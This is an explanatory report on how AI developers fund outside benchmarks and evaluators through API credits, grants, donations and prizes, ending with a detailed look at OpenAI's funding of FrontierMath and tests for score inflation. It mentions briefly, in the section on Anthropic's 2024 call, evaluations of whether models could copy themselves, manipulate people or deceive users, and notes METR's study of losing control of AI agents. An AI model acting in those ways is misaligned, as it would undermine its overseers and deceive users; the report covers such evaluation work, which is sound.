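Adi Singh was still at school when he created MC-Bench, a website that tests AI models by having them build things in the video game Minecraft. Each model writes code to build what a prompt asks for, such as a hot dog or a coffee mug, and visitors vote for the build they prefer before they find out which model made it. According to Digital Watch's *AI models compete in Minecraft building contests*, Singh reasoned that most people know the game, so they can judge a building more easily than a technical score.

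Volunteers developed the site. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba subsidised the runs but had no official role in the project. The expense was probably trivial for these companies. A student without the backing of a research institution would not have met the usual conditions for OpenAI's research credits, and without the subsidies he would have had to pay for every build as the site grew.

All four sponsors had their own models, so MC-Bench was ranking companies that supported it. The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models* reported that Anthropic's Claude models ranked above OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in March 2025. OpenAI's support evidently did not secure it first place. But Anthropic was also a sponsor, so the ranking does not show how a developer that gave nothing would have fared.

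Hiding the models' names protects the vote itself, but credits could influence the organisers' earlier decisions about which models to include and how many builds to generate with each. The volunteers could add a model from one of the four sponsors at little or no cost, but they might have to pay to add one from another company.

MineBench, a similar project that names MC-Bench as an inspiration, does without credits from AI developers. It describes its runs as expensive and asks visitors for donations. It still has a commercial tie, to a sponsor that sells an AI assistant for 3D design, and it earns a commission when visitors use the sponsor's discount code. The site discloses this arrangement.

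### METR

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of advanced AI agents, and it is well known for a chart of the length of tasks that models can complete. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Foundations, individual donors and government bodies fund it. However, it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have provided tokens and access.

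A theft in March 2026 gives some idea of the scale. Someone stole one of METR's API keys and used it to run public models for three weeks. METR (2026) valued the stolen credits at about $600,000, 15 times what Kapoor and colleagues spent on their original 21,730 trials. METR did not notice at first, partly because its staff were used to heavy usage and frequent error messages. Since METR was not paying, there was also "no natural token spend ceiling", and at the time it could not set a limit on that kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

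The $600,000 is the value of the stolen credits to METR's budget, not their cost to the developer, and it doesn't show how much METR normally uses. But METR missed the loss for weeks, so it evidently receives more free access than most academic groups could buy.

METR treats the free tokens as a possible conflict of interest. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, its founder, Barnes, listed free model access and donations from developers' employees among METR's "conflicting incentives". At the time, METR accepted such donations if they did not come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half its funding. It has since stopped accepting these donations but still accepts the free tokens.

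One reason may be that free tokens leave METR more donated money for salaries. Barnes described hiring as the main limit on METR's work, because it competes for researchers with companies that pay extremely well.

A developer can also give evaluators credits for its publicly available models without giving them early access to unreleased ones. In 2024, METR's website mentioned compute credits from developers, while AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* argued that METR seemed to have had no special access to models since the first half of 2023.

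### Effects that need no conditions

API credits can change a benchmark's results even if the developer asks for nothing in return, most directly by affecting which models the evaluator tests. Expensive models are the most likely to go untested if their developers don't provide credits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge API credits from OpenAI for evaluating OpenAI's models. They did not run Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000, and tested the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 instead. The main cause was Opus 4.1's price of $15 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for GPT-5, but credits from Anthropic could have covered the expense. ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, also caps its spending at $10,000 per run.

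Credits can also affect how many runs each model gets. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of two points. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of only 0.9 points, so a subsidised model with five runs has a more reliable score than a rival with one. Publishing averages favours neither model, but if the evaluator publishes each model's best run, the subsidised model's score will be about 2.3 points too high on average, while the rival's will not be inflated.

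Repeat runs matter more for some tests than for others. Arnal and colleagues ran most of their evaluation only once because of the expense. When they gave two of the models three attempts at 72 of the problems, each model got the same result every time on 69 of them, so one trial was probably enough. But in *CFAgentBench*, agents passed far fewer tasks when they had to succeed in all five attempts, and a ranking based on single attempts would have put the models in the wrong order.

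Free tokens may also let an evaluator use a more expensive reasoning setting for one developer's models than for another's. This would not necessarily help the favoured models, since Kapoor and colleagues found that more reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

The effect on criticism is harder to observe. An evaluator that relies on credits for next year's work has a reason to avoid offending the company that provides them, and may soften a conclusion or choose a less awkward subject without being asked. METR uses free tokens for engineering and general research as well as for evaluations, so losing them would disrupt all three.

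None of this proves that credits have stopped anyone from criticizing a developer. Kapoor and colleagues took OpenAI's credits and still reported that a change to OpenAI's API had broken several of their agents. This shows only that a small grant did not prevent a mild complaint. Softened or abandoned criticism leaves no public record, so the absence of known cases is weak evidence that it does not happen.

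### Who could test without credits

The main argument for credits is that without them only rich organisations could run expensive tests. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* predicts that rising bills will leave fewer groups able to check developers' claims, and urges the industry to support independent testers. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded its publisher, is an investor in Artificial Analysis, which could benefit from such support. Still, the prices support the concern. The University of Oxford offers researchers exploratory grants of up to $50 of OpenAI use over six months, according to its *API access* page. Researchers who need more must buy credits. A single pass through one set of software problems with images can cost more than $2,200, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), and a team developing an agent may need dozens of passes.

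Without donated credits, the organisations best able to run benchmarks would include the AI developers themselves. Meta, for example, used its mathematics test to compare models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two Chinese developers. A developer that tests its rivals also has a conflict of interest, so its test is not obviously better than a university's test that runs on donated credits.

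The argument is much weaker for small benchmarks. A graduate student can afford $57 to run *CFAgentBench* on a leading model, so a developer's credits help little and may create a conflict of interest. Evaluators can also make large tests cheaper. *EarlyEval* predicts whether an agent will succeed and stops the run early, which saves tokens and largely preserves the rankings. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* studies how to rank agents using only some of the tasks. Arnal and colleagues let others use a smaller fixed budget per problem and still compare their results fairly with the published ones.

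Only the developer can give outsiders access to a model that is not yet on sale, so cheaper tests and larger grants do not help them evaluate it.

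## Grants, donations and prizes

API credits cover the cost of running a test, but benchmark builders also need cash or donated labour to have virologists, lawyers or programmers write it. Developers provide money through grants, donations to organisations that already run a benchmark, and prizes for new tests. The sums are often far larger than research credits, and the developer usually decides which subjects qualify.

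### Anthropic's 2024 call for tests

In July 2024 Anthropic invited outside organisations to apply for money to build tests. Anthropic's stated reason, in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations*, was that demand for good safety tests was growing faster than the supply.

Much of the call concerned Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, the tiers in its safety policy that determine what protections a model needs as it becomes more capable. Anthropic wanted tests of whether models could carry out cyberattacks, help someone make biological or nuclear weapons, do AI research on their own, copy themselves, manipulate people or deceive their users. It also asked for broader measures, including tens of thousands of science questions and tasks that would challenge graduate students, tests in more languages, and studies of social effects such as bias and emotional dependence. Finally,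 it offered to fund tools, including software that would let experts who cannot program write their own tests, and support for trials comparing thousands of people with and without a model's help.

Anthropic published ten criteria for a good test, and most are sound advice for any benchmark. The questions should be hard, absent from training data, and written or reviewed by subject experts. Human experts should also take the test, to provide a baseline for model scores. Anthropic preferred 1,000 or 10,000 items to 100, though it also valued small, high-quality sets. It wanted formats beyond multiple choice, tests that ran automatically where possible, and enough documentation for others to reproduce the work. It told builders to start with one to five questions and read a model's full responses, because early drafts are often too easy or measure the wrong thing.

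The remaining criterion is that a high score on a safety test should convince experts that the model could cause a major incident. Anthropic explained that experts had usually decided that high scores on earlier tests were no reason to worry. The criterion reduces false alarms, but it fits poorly with the "early warning system" for national security risks that Anthropic requested in the same call, because an early warning has to come before a model can do serious damage.

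Anthropic reviewed applications as they arrived and offered the applicants it selected funding suited to the stage of each project. Grantees could consult its specialists, including the Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities, and the Finetuning team, which adjusts models after their initial training. Their advice can prevent beginners' mistakes, but these consultations could also let people who train Anthropic's models see a test while outsiders were still writing it.

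Anthropic did not state how much money was available, who would own the finished tests, or whether grantees could keep test items secret from the company. BigDATAwire's *Anthropic Looks To Fund Advanced AI Benchmark Development* (2024) reported that Anthropic had appointed a full-time coordinator and was open to investing in projects or buying them. A benchmark that Anthropic bought would no longer be a third-party test of its models. BigDATAwire also warned that grantees might have to adopt Anthropic's definitions of AI safety. This concern applies mainly to tests of the safety levels, because questions on subjects such as chemistry don't depend on those definitions.

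More than two years later, there appears to be no public list of the projects Anthropic funded through this call, or of the benchmarks they produced. Anthropic may have kept some private, which would be sensible for tests about weapons, or funded very few. Other support is mentioned in acknowledgements. The SWE-bench website thanks Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for their "generous support" without giving amounts or naming a programme.

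### Later developer programmes

In April 2025 OpenAI offered its researchers' time through its Pioneers programme. OpenAI (2025) planned to design tests with companies in fields such as law, insurance and accounting, starting with a handful of startups. It would also help the same companies train custom versions of its models for their three most important uses. A legal startup could therefore help define good legal work for a public benchmark while OpenAI tuned a model to that startup's needs. That model would have an advantage on the benchmark even if nobody trained it on the questions.

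Later that year, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in cash grants. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) invited datasets, tests and scoring guides that could inform the company's own safety work as well as the wider field. Applicants had less than three weeks to apply, and more than 1,000 did. An internal panel chose the winners. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it had notified them, but did not name them.

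Anthropic set clearer terms in August 2026, when it launched a $5 million programme for tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. Its example is a person in distress who mentions self-harm only late in a conversation, so the model cannot be judged on any single answer. Vota (2026), in *$5 Million to Test If AI Chatbots Fail Users in Crisis*, reports that grants typically range from $500,000 to $1.5 million, enough for three to ten teams. Anthropic will not veto or delay findings, and grantees must disclose the funding in everything they produce.

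The criteria changed too. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* does not mention the company's safety levels. Anthropic asks builders to check AI graders against human experts and to avoid letting a model grade itself or a closely related one. It suggests at least 100 items for complex conversations and at least 1,000 for single exchanges. It also wants tests to penalise needless refusals as well as harmful answers. This suits a company whose customers dislike refusals, but it also makes clinical sense, since a chatbot can harm someone in a crisis by refusing to talk. Applications closed on 21 September 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

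Google DeepMind offered prizes instead, in a March 2026 contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* invited tests of five mental abilities that Google considered poorly covered, including attention and social cognition. The two best entries in each category would win $10,000 each, and the four best overall $25,000 each, for a total of $200,000. Contest entrants do the work before they know whether they will be paid. This contest gave them a month, which suits a small, clever test better than one that needs hundreds of hours of expert labour.

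Developers also fund individuals. OpenAI launched a safety fellowship in 2026 and expects its fellows to produce papers, benchmarks or datasets, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Anthropic runs a similar programme that provides money, mentoring and computing power.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund with several philanthropies in late 2023, with more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, of more than $5 million in total. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to reward or punish a grantee. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund until it began to close in 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, which the same four developers had founded, then took over,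 so the fund lost a buffer between the companies and the applicants.

Announcements of these programmes rarely cover legal ownership, but some specify who may use the tests.

| Programme | Who can use the finished test | Who sees the items |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 call | Not stated | Possibly Anthropic's advisers; otherwise not stated |
| OpenAI Pioneers | The public, once it is published | OpenAI and its partner from the start |
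| OpenAI mental health grants | OpenAI and other researchers | Not stated |
| Anthropic wellbeing grants | Any developer | Everyone, after open-source release |
| AI Safety Fund's virology test | Safety teams, regulators and academics | The same groups |

Open publication prevents the funder from having exclusive access to the test. Such access was a main objection to OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath. However, an open wellbeing test could lose much of its value to contamination within a few model releases.

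Secrecy is easier to justify for dangerous subjects. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio built the virology test, which has 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, many with original photographs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* lists safety teams among those who can get the test. These presumably include teams at the developers that helped pay for it, so those developers can probably see the questions. Another grantee wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, which the Forum planned to release only after a review of whether publication would be dangerous.

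### The ARC Prize Foundation and its donors

The ARC Prize Foundation accepts donations from developers whose models it ranks on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The foundation's *Announcing ARC Prize Verified* (2025) introduced five AI developers as donors on 4 November 2025. These were probably xAI, Google, Glaive AI, Nous Research and Prime Intellect, which appear in the foundation's lists of supporters, but the lists do not show which gifts were part of that announcement.

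The ARC Prize Foundation's donor page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, listed $100,000 from Google, $50,000 from Glaive AI, $25,000 from Nous Research and $10,000 from Prime Intellect in March 2026. xAI had given $1 million by August 2026, according to AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*. Ndea, an AI company run by the foundation's co-founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, gave $2 million.

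The developers' donations were for ARC-AGI-3, a set of games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal itself. The foundation planned to spend the money on more and better games, the software to run them, and outreach to get researchers to use the benchmark. The donors were helping to pay for the content and promotion of a test that their own models would take.

The ARC Prize Foundation relies on its *Official Testing Policy* to keep donors from influencing results. Donors get no access to hidden tasks or future designs, and no say in which models the foundation tests, how it tests them or when it publishes. The foundation discloses its donors, including those that give API credits. Staff and board members who own shares in a developer, advise it, or have a past or pending job there must disclose this and stay out of decisions about that developer. The donor page lists three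 board members, so if Ndea entered a system, Chollet and Knoop would have to step aside and the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt, would decide alone.

Disclosure is good but incomplete. The donor page includes an anonymous gift of $2,500 and gives no amount for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

A more serious problem is that the ARC Prize Foundation's offers to donors conflict with its own policy. The policy rules out "any special influence over the development of our benchmarks", but the foundation tells potential donors that some of them "may join advisory groups, contributing to next-gen benchmark criteria". A donor who helps set those criteria would influence the next benchmark's development. The foundation may also invite large donors to join its board, and it promises "visibility, access, and influence" on its home page. This may be ordinary fundraising language aimed at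 wealthy individuals, and there is no evidence that a developer has taken such a role.

The rule on hidden tasks is also hard to enforce, because the foundation has to send tasks to a developer's API to test its model. For that reason, it calls these tasks "semi-private". It requires developers to agree not to keep the data, releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year, and compares scores on public and semi-private tasks for signs of a leak. The foundation's own contest uses a separate private set that only a few trusted parties can see. These measures apply to donors and other developers alike, but outsiders cannot confirm that a company has deleted the tasks.

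If a model is already public, the foundation publishes its score within 30 days of finishing the test, so a donor cannot suppress a bad one. If the model is unreleased, the 30 days begin at release, so a poor score for a version that the developer abandons might never appear. The foundation reduces this risk by telling developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback during development.

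In November 2025, four professors joined an academic panel to oversee the process, and the foundation expected to add more. The current policy lists three members. The panel reviews the policy and the methods but not every result, so it is more likely to catch a biased procedure than a favour to one donor.

### Which models ARC Prize tests

Donating does not affect a developer's eligibility for the verified leaderboard, but revenue does. A commercial API must earn more than $10 million a month in gross revenue to qualify. The foundation reasons that a company with that many paying customers is under pressure to build a model that works well in general, so it is less likely to tune the model to the puzzles. This is plausible, though the biggest developers also have the most to gain from publicizing a high score. The threshold excludes young companies, some of which may have the new ideas about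 reasoning that ARC-AGI is supposed to encourage.

Open-source projects can instead post scores on a community leaderboard, and the foundation verifies a few exceptional ones. The complete solution must be public, run in under 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000. The foundation reimburses up to $2,500 for each new high score it verifies. A small company that wants to keep its model closed qualifies under neither set of rules, although the foundation can change its criteria at any time.

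The $10,000 limit also applies to the foundation's own runs. If a benchmark had 100 tasks, the limit would allow $100 per task, which is more than enough for most models but too little for the most expensive ways of using them. OpenAI's high score on an earlier version of ARC-AGI reportedly cost many times the limit. A developer can still announce such a result, but the foundation will not verify it.

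The foundation bases each score on a single run, so no developer benefits from extra attempts, but luck affects each result more than it would if several runs were averaged. The foundation reports costs at retail prices. If it also applies the limit at retail prices, a developer cannot get a longer run for its model by donating credits. The credits could still affect which models the foundation can afford to test, since it acknowledges that it cannot test them all.

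### Philanthropies, governments and other companies

Philanthropic grants can be as large as developers' grants. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,045,620 for a Princeton University team to build a benchmark for AI agents in software engineering, and $739,866 for a similar project at the University of California, Berkeley. Both amounts fall within the typical range for Anthropic's wellbeing grants.

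A philanthropy has no model to sell, so it has less reason to care which developer scores highest. It may still choose the same subjects as developers. Open Philanthropy paid for the Princeton project out of concern about risks from advanced AI, but software engineering is also one of the main commercial uses of AI. A benchmark used to warn the public about what agents can do also gives developers a target. A later Open Philanthropy funding call, which closed in April 2025, covered subjects with less commercial appeal, including how test results can mislead, how outside evaluators can get access to models, and how to verify an audit.

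Government support can be indirect. *YourBench* (2025), a project on custom test sets, used a supercomputer funded by the US National Science Foundation and the state of Illinois. Its researchers also received models and credits from Microsoft, credits from Anthropic, and help from three other companies. Having many backers makes a project less dependent on any one of them, though several of YourBench's backers also sell AI models or computing.

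In Britain, developers have helped fund a government grant programme without running the selection. The UK AI Security Institute has awarded £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Business Today (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its money would not influence the selection. The programme mainly supports research on making AI systems behave as intended, rather than benchmarks. A government could fund benchmarks in the same way, although OpenAI would still be free to stop contributing after any round.

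The ARC Prize Foundation (2025) asked the White House for a federal benchmarking hub and a wider range of independent evaluators. It reported that both appear in the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which does not guarantee funding for either.

Companies that supply or invest in AI developers also fund benchmarks. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, gave grants to SWE-bench and ARC Prize in 2025. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) specifies that these were not investments. Snorkel AI, which sells data for training and testing models, has made a much larger commitment, which began at $3 million in February 2026 and rose to $30 million in October.

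Snorkel AI's *Open Benchmarks Grants* says that grants consist of expert labour, engineering help and computing, and does not mention cash. Open Source For You's *Snorkel AI Unveils First US$3M Open Benchmarks Grant Cohort* (2026) describes the original commitment as an estimated value, so the headline figure partly depends on how Snorkel prices its own services. Unlike a developer, Snorkel does not need a particular model to win, but it benefits if demanding benchmarks increase the demand for expert data. The steering committee includes one of Snorkel's founders and Karthik Narasimhan, the professor who led the Princeton project that Open Philanthropy funded. It is normal for leading researchers to advise funders, but it means a small group of people can influence what several funders support.

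### What developers leave out

Developers mostly ask for tests that help with decisions they already face, such as whether a model needs tighter security, how it should respond to a person in distress, or whether it is good enough to sell to law firms. Some of the tests they fund could produce unwelcome results. A wellbeing benchmark could embarrass Anthropic, and a high score on a weapons test could force it to adopt costly protections.

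AI developers have much less reason to pay for work that mainly benefits other people, such as rerunning the scores in their release announcements, comparing their products with cheaper ones, or investigating how they obtained their training data. Anthropic's long 2024 list included economic effects and emotional dependence, but not energy use, copyright or the treatment of workers who label data. Such work would also require internal records that the company may not want to release.

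Axios reports that OpenAI's offer of free ChatGPT to academics is for mathematics and science in general, not for people who study AI. Some AI researchers have asked for access to models' trained weights and the data behind them. OpenAI and Anthropic answer that restricting access to weights helps prevent misuse. The risk of misuse is a serious reason to restrict weights, but it does not explain why a developer would withhold its electricity use or what it pays its data workers.

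Most of this evidence is about what developers asked for, because they seldom publish what they funded. The AI Safety Fund, however, named its 11 recipients. Their projects are mainly about biological threats, cybersecurity and the oversight of AI agents, and none is about energy, copyright or labour.

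## OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-documented case of a developer paying for an outside benchmark. A public dispute led Epoch AI to publish most of the terms. Epoch AI also withheld some material from OpenAI, which makes it possible to partly check whether OpenAI's access raised its scores.

### From launch to dispute

Epoch AI published FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI added a line to its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark". Epoch AI did not disclose in that line that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

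In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch AI complained in an online post that contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Meyer (2025) describes the reaction in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. The AI critic Gary Marcus attacked OpenAI's presentation of o3 and said the company should reveal whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. OpenAI had not answered Meyer's question about this when he published. Epoch AI publicly clarified the arrangement the same month.

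### What OpenAI paid for

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems from Epoch AI and owned all of them. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had funded a pilot. Epoch AI approached several possible funders before it reached a deal with OpenAI, which supplied technical expertise as well as money. Epoch AI could test any developer's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else, including rival developers.

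When OpenAI announced o3's score, Epoch AI had not finished a held-out set to check it against. In January 2025 Epoch AI was still preparing the set, which would contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the problem statements but not the solutions. OpenAI later commissioned the harder Tier 4, and Epoch AI withheld more of it. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the division of the private problems as it stood before a revision in June 2026.

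| Part of the benchmark | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

The protection is stronger in Tier 4 because OpenAI did not receive the 20 held-out questions. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had 53 problems without their solutions and could, in principle, have hired mathematicians to solve them.

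According to Besiroglu, OpenAI agreed verbally not to train its models on the material. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI kept this promise, and it would still let the company use the problems to compare experimental models. An OpenAI employee denied that the company had used the data to guide its work in developing o3 or its predecessor, o1.

### What the mathematicians knew

The contract required Epoch AI to get OpenAI's permission before disclosing OpenAI's involvement. Epoch AI asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement.

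Epoch AI has given slightly different accounts of what it could have told the mathematicians. Besiroglu said the contract had prevented it from disclosing the source of the money. In its clarification, Epoch AI said it had been free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying. Both statements can be true if Epoch AI could mention a sponsor without naming it. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had disclosed the relationship only to contributors who explicitly asked.

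The mathematicians had also signed agreements to keep the problems secret. According to the contractor's post, most of them believed that only Epoch AI would use their work.

### Why o3 scored 25% and then 10%

Epoch AI later gave o3 a score of about 10%, lower than the result of OpenAI's December test, which OpenAI had run without Epoch AI's involvement. The gap doesn't prove that OpenAI had inflated its result. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three other possible reasons for it: a more powerful harness, more computing power per problem, and a different set of problems. OpenAI had used 180 problems from a version dated 26 November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290 from the version it completed in February 2025.

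The change in problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new problem would still have scored 45 out of 290, or 15.5%. In that case, the harness, the computing power or the model itself must also have made a difference.

There is good evidence that computing power raised OpenAI's FrontierMath scores. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said at the announcement that o3 passed 25% only with aggressive use of computing. Scores for OpenAI's smaller o3-mini showed the same pattern. OpenAI published one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%, and Epoch AI's own test gave 11%. Epoch AI also obtained o3-mini's reasoning from the high-scoring run. The reasoning was extremely long, and in it the model caught many of its own mistakes.

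The two results also come from different versions of o3. The lower score is still evidence against the released model having memorised the benchmark, because OpenAI had most of the solutions by then and a model that could recall them would have scored far above 10%. Having access to the benchmark could still have helped the released model to a smaller degree, or helped the December version to any degree.

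### Scores on the held-out problems

If access to the solutions helped OpenAI's models, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-out ones. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several later models in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its GPT-5.4 article. The GPT-5 Pro row counts problems that the model solved in at least one of two runs.

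| Model | Part | Solved where OpenAI had the solution | Solved where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

In Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI concluded from the GPT-5.2 Pro result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning the model did not seem tuned to the problems OpenAI had. The Tiers 1–3 result is the only one that was better on the problems OpenAI had, and Epoch AI reports that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences is statistically significant.

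These results are reassuring, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. If the two groups of Tier 4 problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The held-out problems were therefore probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the others. The three models were also tested on the same 48 problems, so their results are not independent.

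In Tiers 1–3, the held-out group is too small to show whether GPT-5.4 Pro has an advantage on the other problems. A rough 95% range for the difference in its scores runs from 4 points higher on the held-out problems to 25 points higher on the rest, so it may have no advantage or a large one.

A better test would compare OpenAI's models with models from developers that had no access to the problems. If Claude and Gemini also did better on the held-out Tier 4 problems by a similar amount, the difference would come from the problems. Epoch AI's articles on these records separate the scores on held-out problems from the rest only for OpenAI's models.

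### Errors in the problems

Faulty problems distorted the scores more clearly than OpenAI's access did. In January 2026 Epoch AI found mistakes in two Tier 4 problems, one in the grading program and one in the problem statement. Correcting them raised several models' scores. Epoch AI also found that several models had been giving the right answer to a misprinted public sample problem.

The errors turned out to be much more common. In May, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, with 42% of the original problems changed or removed.

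Epoch AI had earlier misjudged how hard the benchmark was, probably in part because of errors in the problems. In October 2025, it pooled many runs of different models and estimated that models of the time could solve less than 70% of the problems. If a third of the problems have fatal errors, even a perfect mathematician will score only about two-thirds.

Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's account of the update, reports that all scores rose while the rankings stayed broadly the same. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, enough to change a score substantially. Suppose a model had solved 20 of the 48 private problems and failed all 19 faulty ones. If it then solved the 12 corrected problems, its score would rise from 42% (20 of 48) to 78% (32 of 41) without the model being any better at mathematics.

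The general rise in scores after the corrections is also evidence against memorisation. If OpenAI's models had memorised the official answers, they would have reproduced the wrong ones, and their scores would have fallen when Epoch AI corrected them. This reasoning applies only to corrected answers, and Epoch AI also corrected some problem statements.

By September 2026, the leading models had solved nearly all of the problems in FrontierMath. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on the corrected Tier 4, which has 41 private problems.

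| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 97.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 87.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 73.2% |

OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, which slightly inflates all the scores. Astra's score means it failed only one problem, so it must have solved all, or all but one, of the problems Epoch AI had held out. OpenAI's access therefore explains almost none of that result. Claude Fable 5 also beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about two problems, although Anthropic had no special access.

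### Secrecy, access and unfair advantage

Critics of the arrangement made three complaints that are easy to run together, and the evidence for them differs.

The complaint about secrecy is correct, and both organisations are to blame. OpenAI did not let Epoch AI name it at the launch. Epoch AI accepted that condition, told few contributors that an AI company was involved, and waited about a month after the o3 announcement to explain who owned the problems. Contributors therefore could not decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI. Some might have refused, particularly those who saw the benchmark as a warning of dangerous progress and did not want to help a developer improve its models.

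People agree that OpenAI had access to the FrontierMath problems but disagree about whether this was acceptable. Epoch AI presented the benchmark to the public as a way to compare developers, but OpenAI was the only developer that could study the problems. Sevilla acknowledged that this had "diminished confidence" in the results for OpenAI's models. Few people would have objected if OpenAI had bought the test only as a private research target, since a company that pays for one can reasonably expect to use it.

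The charge of unfair advantage is unproven. The evidence from 2026 makes it unlikely that access greatly inflated the scores of OpenAI's recent models. It is much less informative about the version of o3 that OpenAI tested in December 2024, because developers change their training from one model to the next.

Access could also have helped OpenAI build models that really are better at mathematics, and no comparison of FrontierMath scores can detect that. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record on the organization's combined index of mathematics benchmarks but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on its software engineering index. That is what one would expect if a good mathematical target had helped OpenAI, but also if OpenAI simply cared more about mathematics, which would explain why it paid for the benchmark.

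### Epoch AI's funding and rules since the dispute

OpenAI is still a client of Epoch AI, which lists two more projects for it in 2026: an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a new benchmark of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's other work for developers includes model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, the 2026 test of Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The list may leave out projects worth less than $30,000.

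Philanthropic money makes Epoch AI less dependent on these clients than it was when it built FrontierMath. Coefficient Giving gave it $4.1 million in April 2024 and $22.7 million in October 2026. The second grant is nearly half of everything Coefficient Giving has given Epoch AI since 2022. A $1 million commission, for example, would have equalled about a quarter of the 2024 grant but less than a twentieth of the 2026 grant. Epoch AI has another financial interest in the industry because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, within a diversified portfolio.

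Developers that paid for an evaluation have not always received a flattering result. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 and gave it computing credits. Epoch AI did not sign a confidentiality agreement, and it published a score of 2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4. It also disclosed that network and timeout errors had affected eight of the 48 problems, which probably lowered the score.

After the dispute, Epoch AI promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to publish the same information. In June 2025 Sevilla also committed Epoch AI to owning its future benchmarks and to giving AI companies equitable access, either by publishing the tests or by selling access to any company. He worried that confidentiality agreements could stop Epoch AI from publishing what it learned in tests of unreleased models. Epoch AI has since tested at least one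 model before its release, GPT-5.4, and published the results.

Epoch AI applied the new rules to FrontierMath: Open Problems, which it launched in full in July 2026 and owns outright. The benchmark consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, so there are no solutions to leak. For each one, Epoch AI wrote a verifier, a program that checks whether a proposed answer works. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI offers access to the verifiers for a fee, on the same terms for all buyers and with no exclusivity.

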